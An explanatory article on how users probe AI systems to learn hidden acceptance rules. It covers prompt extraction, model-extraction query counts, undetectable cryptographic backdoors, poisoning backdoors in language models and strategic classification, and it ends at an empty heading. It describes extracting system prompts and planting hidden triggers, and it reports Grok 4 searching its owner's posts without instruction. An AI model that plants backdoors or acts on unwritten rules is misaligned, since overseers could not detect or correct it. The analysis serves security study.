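# Hidden acceptance criteria in AI systems and how users reverse-engineer them

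## What a hidden acceptance rule is and who tries to learn it

A hidden acceptance rule determines whether a system accepts a person's request, application or answer, but the person cannot see it. Governments and companies relied on such rules long before chatbots existed. The US Internal Revenue Service, for instance, scores tax returns to choose which ones to audit and keeps the formula and the scores secret, as Cofone and Strandburg describe in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019). Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, have made hidden rules much easier to create, because a company can write a rule in ordinary English and have the model apply it to whatever a customer types. Customers can often learn something about the rule by probing, which means sending chosen inputs and studying the answers.

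Suppose an online shop runs a chatbot for refund claims. The shop has instructed it to approve any claim of up to $80 on an order from the last 30 days, but to send any claim that mentions a lawyer to a member of staff, whatever the amount. The chatbot declines everything else with a polite stock sentence and invites the customer to write to head office. Customers see only a text box and the outcome of their claim, not these rules.

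### Where the rule can sit

The likeliest home for these instructions is the system prompt, the text that the operator of a chatbot gives the model before the user's first message. Users do not normally see it, although Anthropic publishes the prompts of its Claude chat service. A security guideline, OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, gives an example close to the refund case: a bank's chatbot whose prompt contains a daily transaction limit of $5,000 and a total loan limit of $10,000. (OWASP is a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security.)

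The same rule could reach the model in other ways. The shop may keep its refund policy in a staff handbook, with software fetching the relevant page and adding it to the model's input whenever a claim arrives. Or the limit may appear in the description of a tool, such as a payment function labelled "for amounts up to $80 only". SecureFlag, a security-training company, counts retrieved policy text and tool descriptions, along with system prompts, as "hidden context". OWASP (2026) also adopted the term in its August list of the main risks to applications built on language models, replacing "system prompt leakage" with "hidden context exposure".

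An operator may not see all of this context either. In August 2025 Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, used OpenAI's developer API to ask GPT-5 for the current date without supplying any instructions. The model returned the right date. When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the date in French. Willison concluded that GPT-5 probably had a hidden prompt in addition to the one developers write. A shop that builds on someone else's model can therefore be subject to rules it did not set.

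A rule can also be enforced outside the model, in a separate filter. The shop's payment system could reject every refund above $80, whatever the chatbot had promised. A customer who knew the limit could then still get no more than $80 on a claim, whereas if the limit exists only in the prompt, a customer who talks the model out of its instructions may get $500. OWASP therefore tells developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control, and to enforce critical limits in ordinary software that gives the same result every time. It considers disclosing the limits in the bank example less dangerous than relying on a language model to enforce them.

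The last place the rule can be is in the trained model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose the shop wrote no instructions and instead trained a model on 100,000 past decisions by its staff. If the staff were kinder to people who wrote long, courteous messages, the model may have learned to do the same. Courtesy would then be part of the rule even though nobody wrote it down or wanted it. Cofone and Strandburg cite a warning that an algorithm can rely on patterns its human users neither know about nor intend.

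A deployed chatbot has also shown behaviour that nobody wrote down. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. According to xAI's account, which Willison reproduces, nobody had instructed the model to do this. It had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and so searched for what the company or Musk might have said. xAI then added a line to the prompt to stop this. When a rule arises this way, no document exists to leak, and an operator that wanted to disclose the rule would first have to probe its own system.

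### What a user can recover

A user trying to learn the refund rule might want its wording, a rule that makes the same decisions, or a single fact about it. Some of these are much harder to get than others.

Users cannot work out a rule's exact wording from accept-or-decline answers, because different wordings can produce the same decisions, as "approve up to $80" and "decline anything over eighty dollars" do. To get the wording, a user needs a leak or a successful prompt extraction, which means getting the model to reveal its system prompt. Even the exact wording may not match what the model does, because models don't always follow their instructions. A model told to stop at $80 might approve $85 for a customer who describes a hardship.

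A functional copy is a reconstruction that gives the same decisions as the hidden rule, whatever its wording. For the refund chatbot it would have to include the limit, the 30 days and the lawyer clause, down to whether "solicitor" counts as "lawyer". Theory offers a neat illustration of why a copy can be easier to get than the original form. Suppose the shop approves a claim if the order is recent and cheap, or if the item arrived broken and the customer sent a photograph. The following list of requirements produces identical decisions:

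- recent or broken
- recent or photographed
- cheap or broken
- cheap or photographed

A claim must meet all four. In *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, Rivest reports a result by Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant about rules of this type. Finding a rule of the original "these conditions, or those conditions" shape that fits a given set of examples is NP-complete, which means no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists expect none exists. The problem can be solved efficiently if the learner may answer in the form of the list. A prober who cares only about the decisions can choose this easier form.

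Most people need much less than a copy of the rule. A customer with a broken $45 mug from last week wants to know whether a claim like hers will be accepted. She can find out by filing one claim, without learning about the limit or the lawyer clause.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, turned this modest aim into a formal problem, with spam filters as their case. The spammer has an ideal message and a cost function *a*, which measures how much each altered version *x* loses in selling power. The filter *c* returns 1 for messages it blocks and 0 for messages it lets through. What the spammer wants is a message that passes at the lowest cost:

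minimal adversarial cost = min *a*(*x*) over all *x* with *c*(*x*) = 0

This definition doesn't require an accurate model of the filter, which can save a lot of work. Lowd and Meek studied filters that add up weights for yes-or-no features, such as the presence of a word, and compare the total with a threshold. For such a filter, finding out whether a feature can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete. Yet if all changes count equally, a spammer can efficiently find a passing message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extended the approach to a broader family of filters, again without reconstructing the boundary between what they block and what they pass.

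This only partly carries over to a chatbot. Lowd and Meek assume that the spammer knows which features matter, can test any message, and starts with one blocked and one passing example. A customer seeking a refund can usually guess that price and date matter, but few would think to try the word "lawyer".

### The people who probe

People probe such systems for different reasons. Nearly all of them have only black-box access: they can send inputs and see outputs, but cannot inspect the model's weights, code or training data.

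Attackers want money or forbidden output. Applicants (people making a claim or applying for a loan or job) want a favourable decision, or at least the reason for an unfavourable one, which the law in some fields requires the decision-maker to give. Competitors want a functional copy so they can offer the same service without paying to develop it. Journalists and independent writers want information that the public ought to have, or that the company never documented. Willison has described having to reverse-engineer two new Claude features because Anthropic had released them with little more than short announcements. He also wrote that he would be much more comfortable with GPT-5's hidden prompt if he knew exactly what it contained.

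Auditors test whether a system treats people lawfully and works as its operator claims, but how much access they need is disputed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields evidence about the system actually in use and works for any kind of model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more. The refund chatbot shows how both claims can be true. An auditor who submits a few hundred claims will find the $80 limit, but will miss the lawyer clause unless one of those claims happens to mention a lawyer. Reading the prompt would have revealed the clause in a minute.

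Suppose someone discovers the lawyer clause and posts it on a forum. A customer with a genuine $300 claim can use it to reach a human. A fraudster will avoid the word "lawyer", because staff ask questions. A journalist may write about a shop that reserves human attention for people who threaten to sue, and an auditor may ask whether the clause favours customers who know their rights. A rival shop may copy the idea. The shop cannot easily stop fraudsters from finding the clause without also stopping auditors, because both send similar test messages.

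### Gaming and improvement

Operators usually defend secrecy as a way to prevent gaming. Cofone and Strandburg use a definition from the legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky, in which a person games an algorithm by changing their behaviour to shift its estimate without changing the characteristic it is supposed to measure. For example, a customer who wants $150 back for a coat games the $80 limit by filing separate $75 claims for the coat and its detachable lining, because this changes the amounts on the form but not the merits of the claim.

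Improvement means changing the quality itself, so that the user deserves a better decision. A customer who learns that only recent orders qualify may start opening parcels on the day they arrive and reporting faults immediately. The shop can then still inspect the goods and recover the money from the courier, which makes the claim better for the shop too.

Some cases fall between the two. Suppose a customer reports that her lamp arrived broken and mentions that it was a present for her sister, a lawyer. Her $40 claim goes to the staff queue. She resubmits it without mentioning her sister and gets her money in seconds. By the definition she has gamed the rule, yet the shop would have wanted this outcome. Cofone and Strandburg count such corrections of an algorithm's mistakes among the benefits of disclosure. In their view, gaming does harm only when the rule relies on a proxy (a measurable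 stand-in for what the decision-maker cares about) that is loosely tied to the real criterion, people can alter that proxy in practice, and altering it leads to wrong decisions. They argue that this happens far less often than governments and companies suggest.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the case for secrecy

Computer security experts have long distrusted secret rules. In an 1883 essay on military cryptography, Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher system. One was that the system must not depend on secrecy and that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure when an opponent knows everything about it except the key. Designers can still keep a design private, but they should assume the opponent has it. OWASP gives similar advice in its 2026 list, according to SC World, a cybersecurity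 news outlet. It tells developers to assume that outsiders can discover hidden context, and to keep passwords and other credentials out of it. A refund system built on this principle could publish its $80 limit, because it would rely for protection on order records, which show whether the customer bought the item, and on a cap in the payment system.

On the opposing view, a test works because what it measures usually goes together with what matters, and publishing the test can break that link. Once the shop announces its limit, claims for $79 will multiply, and a small sum will no longer be a sign of a minor, honest complaint. Tax offices reason in the same way. Cofone and Strandburg report Bernard Harcourt's argument that if the criteria for audits became public, people who did not meet them would know they could cheat safely. Order records and payment caps would not prevent this, since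 nobody in the example has broken into anything. Still, the argument does not settle the matter, even for the operator. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) models a firm whose users respond to what they know of its algorithm, and identifies a broad set of conditions under which openness leaves the firm better off.

Operators cannot treat an acceptance rule like a cryptographic key, the one element that stays secret while everything else is known. Rivest's comparison of codebreaking with machine learning helps explain why. A codebreaker looking for a key and a program learning an unknown function have much the same task, which is to work out from inputs and outputs which member of a known family of functions is in use. Cryptographers choose families that make this task infeasible. On the standard assumption that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, they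 can construct functions that no efficient procedure can distinguish from random ones, even when the opponent picks the inputs. Ciphers in practical use normally have no good approximations either, so a nearly correct key is useless.

Unlike a secret key, a refund rule has to treat similar claims in similar ways. From one approval at $60, a customer can infer that the limit is at least $60 and that a $59 claim would have passed too. A rough guess is also useful. If the limit is $80, someone who believes it is $75 loses at most $5 a claim. A shop also can't replace its limit as easily as a bank can replace a stolen key overnight, because a new key works as well as the old one, but a new limit changes how much money the shop gives away.

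In principle, an operator could build a rule that resists probing. Rivest cites a proof by Dana Angluin and Michael Kharitonov that, under common cryptographic assumptions, no efficient learner can predict logical formulas in general, even when it chooses the inputs. The proof relies on a cipher hidden inside the formula. A refund rule like this would give unrelated answers to nearly identical claims, and customers would reasonably call it arbitrary.

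A system reveals something about a useful rule each time it applies the rule. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack, UMPeek, that exploits this in AI assistants that hold a private profile of their user. UMPeek looks for choices that the request left open and the assistant's response filled in. It counts only choices that affect the answer or action, not style or stock phrases. If a request does not mention diet and the recommendation is vegetarian, UMPeek records a vegetarian diet as a hypothesis about the profile, and later interactions can add evidence. The secret in this case is a fact about a person and not an acceptance rule, but it leaks for the same reason, because the profile is useful only if it influences answers, and those answers can reveal it.

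How much this matters depends on how often an outsider can test the rule. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to reconcile computer scientists' distrust of secrecy with the case for keeping secrets. According to Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, he concluded that secrecy helps little when an attacker can easily probe a system, and makes more sense when probing is impossible, expensive or pointless. The refund chatbot is fairly easy to probe because it replies within seconds at any hour, although each serious test requires a real order. A taxpayer trying to learn the audit formula gets only one answer a year, and a failed experiment may lead to a fine.

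## How many attempts it takes to learn a hidden rule

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. After *k* such answers, a prober can tell apart at most 2^*k* rules. This sets a minimum number of attempts, which a prober can reach for a simple rule.

### Finding a single limit

Suppose a customer knows that a refund chatbot has a secret limit, and that it is a whole number of dollars from 0 to 1,023. The customer can find the limit by bisection, which means making each claim in the middle of the range that remains. The first claim is for $512. If the chatbot declines it, the limit must be lower, which rules out half the possibilities. With a limit of $80, the claims are for 512, 256, 128, 64, 96, 80, 88, 84, 82 and 81 dollars. The chatbot approves only the claims for $64 and $80, and the tenth answer leaves $80 as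 the only possible limit. Doubling the range adds only one claim, so finding a limit anywhere up to about a million dollars would take 20 claims.

Suppose one answer in ten is wrong at random. All ten answers would then be right only 35% of the time, and one early mistake permanently sends the search into the wrong half. The customer can make each claim five times and take the majority answer. A majority of five is wrong only if at least three answers are wrong, which happens about 0.9% of the time. The whole search now takes 50 claims and has about an 8% chance of failing. With nine repeats, it takes 90 claims and fails less than 1% of the time.

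Cleverer schemes need fewer claims, because an answer that is wrong one time in ten still carries about half a bit of information. For attacks on language models in general, *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) puts the minimum number of queries at log(1/*ε*) divided by the information in each answer, where *ε* is the error rate the attacker will accept.

Repeating a claim helps only if the chatbot's errors are independent. A chatbot that misreads a certain phrase may misread it every time, and the customer would have to reword the claim to discover the problem.

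### Rules with many features

Most acceptance rules depend on more than one feature. If a claim has 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the order is recent or the item was on sale, there are about a million possible combinations, but a prober rarely has to try them all. Lowd and Meek showed that if the rule is a list of conditions that must all hold, and the prober has one example that meets them, one query per feature is enough. The customer takes an approved claim and changes one feature at a time. If the chatbot now declines, that feature is one of the conditions. No method can always use fewer than 20 queries for 20 features, because each feature may or may not be a condition and each answer settles only one such question.

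The count rises quickly when a rule offers alternatives, as in "recent and cheap, or broken and photographed". If each alternative combines up to *k* conditions, none of them negative, Lowd and Meek's method takes on the order of *n*^*k* queries, where *n* is the number of features. With 100 features there are 161,700 possible groups of three. If a rule has no useful structure, the prober may need an exponential search. Lowd and Meek give the example of a filter that passes exactly two messages. A spammer who has one of them can find the other only by trying combinations until it turns up.

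Scoring rules are easier. Suppose the shop adds up weighted points for the amount, the age of the order and other numerical features, and declines any claim whose total exceeds a threshold. The attack on a rule of this kind has three steps:

1. Start with one declined and one approved claim. Change the features of the first, one at a time, to match the second until the answer flips. This takes at most *n* queries and identifies a feature that matters.
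2. Bisect on that feature to find a claim very close to the threshold.
3. From there, change each of the other features until the answer flips. The size of the change needed shows how much weight the feature has compared with the first one.

The number of queries needed per feature grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy the prober wants. If the search for each feature takes roughly ten queries, a rule with 20 features would take about 200.

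Lowd and Meek also tested their method for yes-or-no features on two spam filters that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated spammer started with one spam message and one legitimate message and could add or remove any of 23,000 dictionary words. The median attack took 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other. When the spammer used only the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000, but the disguised messages needed more changes. More than half the successful attacks made at most 17% more word changes than the minimum needed. But in 16% of runs against the first filter and 28% against the second, the spammer never found a word that changed the outcome. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and they say that knowledge of the field can reduce the number of queries considerably.

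### What a confidence score adds

Many commercial prediction services return more than a decision. They also report a confidence score, such as a 73.2% probability that an applicant will repay. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how much this gives away. One of their targets was logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions. It multiplies each feature *x* by a weight *w*, adds a constant *β*, and turns the total into a probability *p*:

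*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *β*))

Anyone who sees *p* can reverse the last step, since log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *β*. Each answer gives one linear equation in the unknowns *w* and *β*. A model with *d* features has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 suitable queries reveal it completely. For the models tested, this took 41 queries on average and would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices at the time. The amount of training data did not affect the number of queries needed.

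When Tramèr and colleagues removed the scores and used only the decisions, the attacks still worked but needed many more queries. The averages below are for copies that agreed with the original on at least 98% of inputs:

| Type of model | Queries with scores | Queries with decisions only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two outcomes | 41 | 2,050 |
| Logistic regression, several outcomes | 260 | 26,000 |
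| Small neural network | 5,410 | 108,200 |

In the two-outcome case, a prober who could tolerate a few errors needed 827 queries instead of 2,050. The gap exists because a score holds far more than one bit. Amazon's service reported scores to 16 significant digits, enough for about 53 bits.

Scores also exposed decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of questions. Applicants who end up on the same branch get the same score, so the score identifies the branch. Tramèr and colleagues trained a tree on a public set of German credit records, put it on the BigML service, and copied it exactly from a second account, using 1,150 queries in under 11 minutes. They needed fewer queries because BigML accepted forms with blank fields and listed the fields the tree had used. When they filled in every field, they needed 1,722 queries.

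Low counts like these may partly reflect the data attackers already have. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that much of the reported success in copying models comes from attackers' access to suitable data, and that research on learning from few examples reports less impressive results. This objection hardly applies to the 41-query attack, which uses only algebra and works with random inputs. It matters more for neural networks, where an attacker without realistic examples may waste most of the queries.

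Researchers have learned to recover the internal weights of some neural networks from their decisions alone. According to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), attacks published in 2020 and 2024 needed exact numerical outputs, whereas a 2025 attack needed only the final label, such as "dog" or "car", and ran in polynomial time, meaning that the work grew at a manageable rate with the size of the network. However, the paper describes an obstacle that arises when one of the network's many small units is almost always switched on. To learn that unit's weights, the attacker has to find inputs at which it switches off, and this becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks.

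Other work has made the attacks faster. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) removed a slow step and sped up extraction by several orders of magnitude, with tests on simple networks and on LeNet-5, a small image classifier. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) followed a month later. These attacks are still far from recovering the weights of a large language model. But a customer who wants the refund rule doesn't need the weights, because the rule is much simpler than the model that applies it.

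### Rules that probing misses

Bisection works because a limit affects a large share of possible claims, whereas the lawyer clause affects very few. If one ordinary claim in 1,000 mentions a lawyer, and an auditor submits 300 ordinary claims, there is a 26% chance that at least one will mention a lawyer.

For a rule that fires on a fraction *p* of random inputs, the chance of missing it in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to one half gives *n* ≈ 0.693/*p*. A rule that fires on one input in a million takes about 693,000 random tries for an even chance of seeing it once, and about three million for a 95% chance. Almost all the answers are the expected one, so each carries about 0.00002 bits of information on average. A hint can greatly reduce the number of tries. For example, an auditor who suspects that the word "lawyer" matters can check with one claim.

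Someone who controls a model's training can make the trigger impossible to guess. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company, "Snoogle", to build its loan classifier. Snoogle secretly sells applicants advice on how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the bank's model always approves them.

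The first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can forge a signature in a reasonable time, even after seeing many genuine ones. Snoogle builds this check into the classifier, which treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier approves the loan. Otherwise it makes the same decision as the original model.

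Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient (again, polynomial-time) tester who can query both versions will find even one application on which they differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute, hard to reverse) exist, a standard assumption in cryptography that nobody has proved. The theorem does not cover a tester with unlimited computing power. Reading the model's code could reveal the signature check but would not give the tester an application that triggers it.

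A second construction stays hidden even from someone who inspects the code. Snoogle uses the bank's data and the agreed training method, and tampers only with the random numbers the method needs. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, no efficient tester can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model, even with access to all the model's weights and training data. The proof covers a particular kind of network with one hidden layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept. This trigger is also easier to copy, because anyone who sees an application before and after the alteration can work out the change and apply it to other applications.

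The theorems apply only to hidden acceptance rules whose triggers almost never occur in ordinary data, because the backdoored model has to look like a model without a backdoor on that data. A lender could use this method to hide a favour for a few insiders, but not a rule that rejects one in ten ordinary applicants, because the rejections would show up in the results.

How the trigger gets into the model also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered attackers who plant a trigger only through the labels on training examples. For the attack to work, the model has to learn the trigger from those examples. A defender who has as many labelled examples and knows the training procedure can run the same procedure and learn the trigger too, so the attacker cannot plant one that is too hard for this defender to learn. Experiments on four language models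 with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this argument. Attacker and defender both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the text, and both did no better than chance when it was a cryptographically hard key. The result does not contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attacker works through the random numbers used in training or changes the model directly.

Kaneko's defender is much better placed than a customer, who cannot see the weights and has no examples labeled as triggering or not. An auditor with legal powers might get both the weights and the examples.

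The bank could also disable a trigger without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that runs the model on several copies of each application, each with random noise added, and averages the answers, so that a tiny alteration no longer decides the outcome. The noise has to be larger than the alteration, and more noise makes the model less accurate for everyone. An attacker who knows the noise level can plant a trigger that needs a larger alteration.

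### When secrecy is worth having

Swire argues that keeping a defence secret does the most good when disclosure would help attackers a lot and defenders little. Disclosure can help defenders by, for instance, alerting them to a flaw they can fix. Secrecy also works best against a first attack. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft of the argument, lists three factors that determine how close an attack is to a first attack: whether attackers can try repeatedly, whether they learn from each try, and whether they can share what they learned with each other.

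Swire's main example is a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first intruder, but anyone who sees the fall will walk around it, and a post on an internet bulletin board can warn others. But an intruder can pass a hidden camera many times without learning where it is. A shop that declines a suspicious claim on the spot reveals its response immediately, as the pit does, while accepting the claim and quietly reviewing it a month later is closer to using a hidden camera.

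A loan applicant who can apply only once a year is close to Swire's ideal case for secrecy. Suppose a lender has a secret minimum monthly income that could be any of 1,024 values, spaced $10 apart. Finding it by bisection would take ten applications, and therefore ten years, even if the applicant could state any income and the lender never changed the rule. In practice, the applicant learns only whether this year's application succeeded.

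If 500 such applicants post their incomes and results on a forum, the minimum must lie between the highest income that failed and the lowest that passed. If the incomes are spread evenly over the range, that gap will typically be about four steps, or $40. One year of shared results would therefore narrow the range nearly as much as bisection, even though nobody is bisecting. A real forum would do worse, because some people misreport their income and lenders consider many other things.

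Secrecy protects complicated rules and rare exceptions against an automated agent with 5,000 tries, but it doesn't protect a simple limit. The agent could find the single limit in ten tries. It could also copy a logistic regression of the size that Tramèr and colleagues tested, even without scores. It would probably fail against either of Lowd and Meek's spam filters, and it would have only a 0.5% chance of hitting a one-in-a-million trigger at random.

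Critics raised two practical objections in 2004. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, pointed out that defenders find it hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt, and that those who guess too low will trust a secret for too long. Swire agreed that this is often hard to estimate. The other objection was that an attacker can run a program as many times as necessary. Swire replied that the objection fails when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker has only occasional access, and Aitel (2004) answered that reply in *Re: Security & Obscurity*. A refund chatbot runs on the shop's own system, so the shop can decide how many tries a customer gets.

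In the 2001 draft, Swire also argued that openness can strengthen a system, because outsiders find faults and the owner has a reason to repair them, and that it can make the owner more accountable. Swire expected government agencies and companies with monopoly power to keep more secret than is good for society. An operator's preference for secrecy is therefore weak evidence that secrecy is needed.

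### Rate limits, random answers and changing rules

The simplest defence is a rate limit. If the shop accepts one claim per customer per day, bisection takes ten days, while an attack that needs 2,050 answers takes more than five years. With 100 accounts, the longer attack would take three weeks. The limit also makes honest customers wait until the next day if they mistype an order number or have two broken items from different orders.

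*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes making each user's computer solve a puzzle before it can read the answer. The puzzle gets harder as the system's estimate of what that account has learned goes up, so ordinary users should notice little. The answers remain as accurate as before. A prober could still avoid the harder puzzles by spreading queries across many accounts, unless the operator can link them.

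Withholding scores also slows down anyone probing the system, by a factor of 50 to 100 for the logistic regressions that Tramèr and colleagues tested. But it keeps applicants from learning whether they narrowly missed or had no chance.

Random decisions are a worse trade-off. If the shop reverses one decision in ten at random, a search that repeats each claim five times takes 50 claims instead of ten, which a program can make in minutes, while one honest claimant in ten gets the wrong result. Kaneko cites a result by Angluin and Laird on learning from random examples with wrong labels. If a fraction *η* of the labels are wrong, the number of examples needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2*η*)². At 10% errors, the factor is only about 1.6. To raise it to 25, the shop would have to get 40% of its decisions wrong.

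The shop could instead make its errors permanent, so that the same claim always gets the same wrong answer. Repeating a claim would then be useless, but the prober could change the amount by a cent and try again. Two customers with almost identical claims would also get opposite results for no reason the shop could defend.

Swire's remedy for the pit was to fill it in and dig another elsewhere before the next intruder arrives. Changing a hidden rule works the same way if the operator changes it faster than probers can learn it, and in ways they can't predict. This suits a lender whose applicants get one try a year. Lowd and Meek asked whether knowledge of a spam filter would still be useful after it was retrained, but left the question open.

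Suppose the shop with the refund chatbot picks a new whole-dollar limit between $60 and $100 each month. A prober can find which of the 41 possible limits applies in six claims. An honest customer with an $85 claim may succeed in March and fail in April, while a fraudster can ignore the changes by claiming $60 every time.

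## When hiding a rule reduces gaming: the formal models

Whether an operator should hide a rule depends on how many tries it takes to learn the rule, what people do once they know it or think they know it, and whether the operator allowed for that behavior when choosing it. The field that studies these questions is called strategic classification, after a paper that opens with the example of a school predicting applicants' success from the number of books in their parents' home. The number predicts well until parents hear that the school uses it and fill an attic with unread books.

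### A published rule and the response to it

In that paper, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, described a game between a designer and an applicant:

1. The designer publishes a rule *f*, which gives every set of features either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject).
2. The applicant, whose true features are *x*, chooses which features *y* to show. Changing *x* into *y* costs *c*(*x*, *y*), and the applicant picks the *y* that makes *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*) as large as possible.
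3. The designer applies the rule to *y*, and succeeds if the decision is the one that *x* deserved.

Moving from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so a rejected applicant changes features only if some change that gets them accepted costs less than 2. An applicant the rule already accepts changes nothing. Because the designer knows the costs, it can predict how applicants will respond to any rule and publish the rule that will be most accurate after they respond.

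Suppose a lender's applicants repay if their true credit score is at least 600 and default otherwise. Anyone can fake up to 40 points, for instance by opening and closing accounts at the right time, but faking more would cost more than the loan is worth. If the lender publishes a cut-off of 600, everyone with a true score of 560 or more gets a loan. If it publishes 640, only applicants with a true score of at least 600 can reach the cut-off. The lender then makes no mistakes, but an applicant with a true score of 610 has to fake 30 points to get a loan she deserved anyway.

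Real rules use many features, which makes the best rule harder to find. Hardt and colleagues gave an efficient method that comes as close as desired to the best possible accuracy when costs are "separable". This roughly means that each state, such as owning 100 books, has its own cost, and moving from one state to another costs the difference. They proved that for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard. They tested their method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

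Hardt and colleagues hoped that published rules of this kind could sometimes perform as well as secret ones. They considered secrecy a fragile defence but accepted that it might be necessary in some cases.

### The burden on qualified applicants

The lender in the example has moved the cost of gaming onto its good customers. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden. It is the average, over all qualified people, of the least each would have to spend to be accepted:

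burden(*f*) = average over qualified *x* of [ min *c*(*x*, *y*) over all *y* that *f* accepts ]

Suppose the scores of qualified applicants range evenly from 600 to 800. With a cut-off of 640, one in five of them has to fake, by 20 points on average, so the burden is 4 points per qualified applicant. With a cut-off of 620, one in ten has to fake, by 10 points on average, and the burden falls to 1 point. But unqualified applicants with true scores from 580 to 599 now get loans too.

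Milli and colleagues proved that this conflict arises whenever it costs more to look like a better prospect and nothing to look like a worse one. As the cut-off rises from the level that would be best without gaming, accuracy increases up to a point and then falls, while the burden never decreases. Any cut-off that is more accurate than the starting one also imposes a higher burden. They argue that a designer should usually choose a cut-off between the two extremes, which are 600 and 640 in the example. They also show that the burden can fall more heavily on a disadvantaged group, such as one for whom each faked point costs more, and that this gap widens as the designer chooses a more accurate cut-off.

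### The price of opacity

Now suppose the lender keeps its cut-off of 640 but stops publishing it. An applicant with a true score of 610 has heard that 600 is enough, so she does not try to raise her score. The lender rejects her, although she would have repaid.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied this kind of lender, which builds a gaming-resistant rule and then hides it as an extra precaution. Applicants form a guess *g* about the rule *f* from the cases they have seen, and respond to *g*. If error(*f*, *g*) is the share of wrong decisions that results, then

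price of opacity = error(*f*, *g*) − error(*f*, *f*)

The second term is the error when the lender publishes the rule, because applicants then respond to *f* itself. A positive price means that hiding the rule made the lender less accurate.

Small errors in the guess can have large effects. If everyone believes the cut-off is 630 when it is really 640, applicants with true scores from 600 to 629 fake a score of exactly 630, and those from 630 to 639 think they have already passed. The lender rejects all of them, so a 10-point error denies loans to everyone in a 40-point band. A guess 10 points too high does much less damage. Applicants from 610 to 649 fake a score of 650 and pass, and only those from 600 to 609 give up because 650 looks out of reach.

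Ghalme and colleagues proved that the price of opacity, the increase in error from hiding a rule, is positive whenever the share of people whose outcome depends on publication is more than twice the published rule's error. Let *A* be the share of people whom the rule judges correctly if published and wrongly if hidden, and *B* the share for whom the reverse is true. The price is *A* − *B*, and the share whose outcome depends on publication is *E* = *A* + *B*, so the price equals *E* − 2*B*. The published rule misjudges everyone counted in *B*, so *B* can't be larger than that rule's error. The price must therefore be positive if *E* is more than twice the error. In the example, the published rule makes no mistakes, so hiding it increases error if it changes anyone's outcome.

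Secrecy changes outcomes only by rejecting people whom the published rule would have accepted. It can therefore improve this lender's accuracy only by shutting out unqualified people who would otherwise have faked successfully. Suppose the lender chose 620 as a compromise and nobody reacts to the hidden rule. The lender correctly rejects applicants from 580 to 599, whom it would have accepted under a published rule, but wrongly rejects those from 600 to 619. If more applicants are in the lower band than in the upper one, secrecy improves accuracy and the price of opacity is negative. Ghalme and colleagues found a persistently negative price in one of their simulations, with scores drawn from two overlapping bell curves.

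The main experiment used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. A model predicted whether Prosper had given a request one of its better credit grades, using six features that borrowers can influence, such as their use of bank cards. Simulated borrowers saw a number of past decisions, inferred a rule and adjusted their features. When they had seen few decisions, hiding the rule reduced accuracy by about 9 percentage points. The loss was still about 4 points when each borrower had seen 4,096 decisions, far more than a real applicant could collect. In a simpler simulation with a single score, the loss started near 50 points and levelled off at about 30, even though the borrowers' guesses were nearly right by then.

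The researchers also simulated borrowers learning about the rule only from their contacts in Prosper's old social network, up to friends of friends. One woman would have got her loan with her true details, but lenders had turned down all but one of her contacts. This gave her such a distorted idea of the rule that she changed her details and was rejected. A better-connected borrower guessed correctly that she would pass and left her details unchanged. The data are real, but the borrowers' reactions are simulated, and the results depend on borrowers trusting their guesses completely.

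### A rule designed to stay secret

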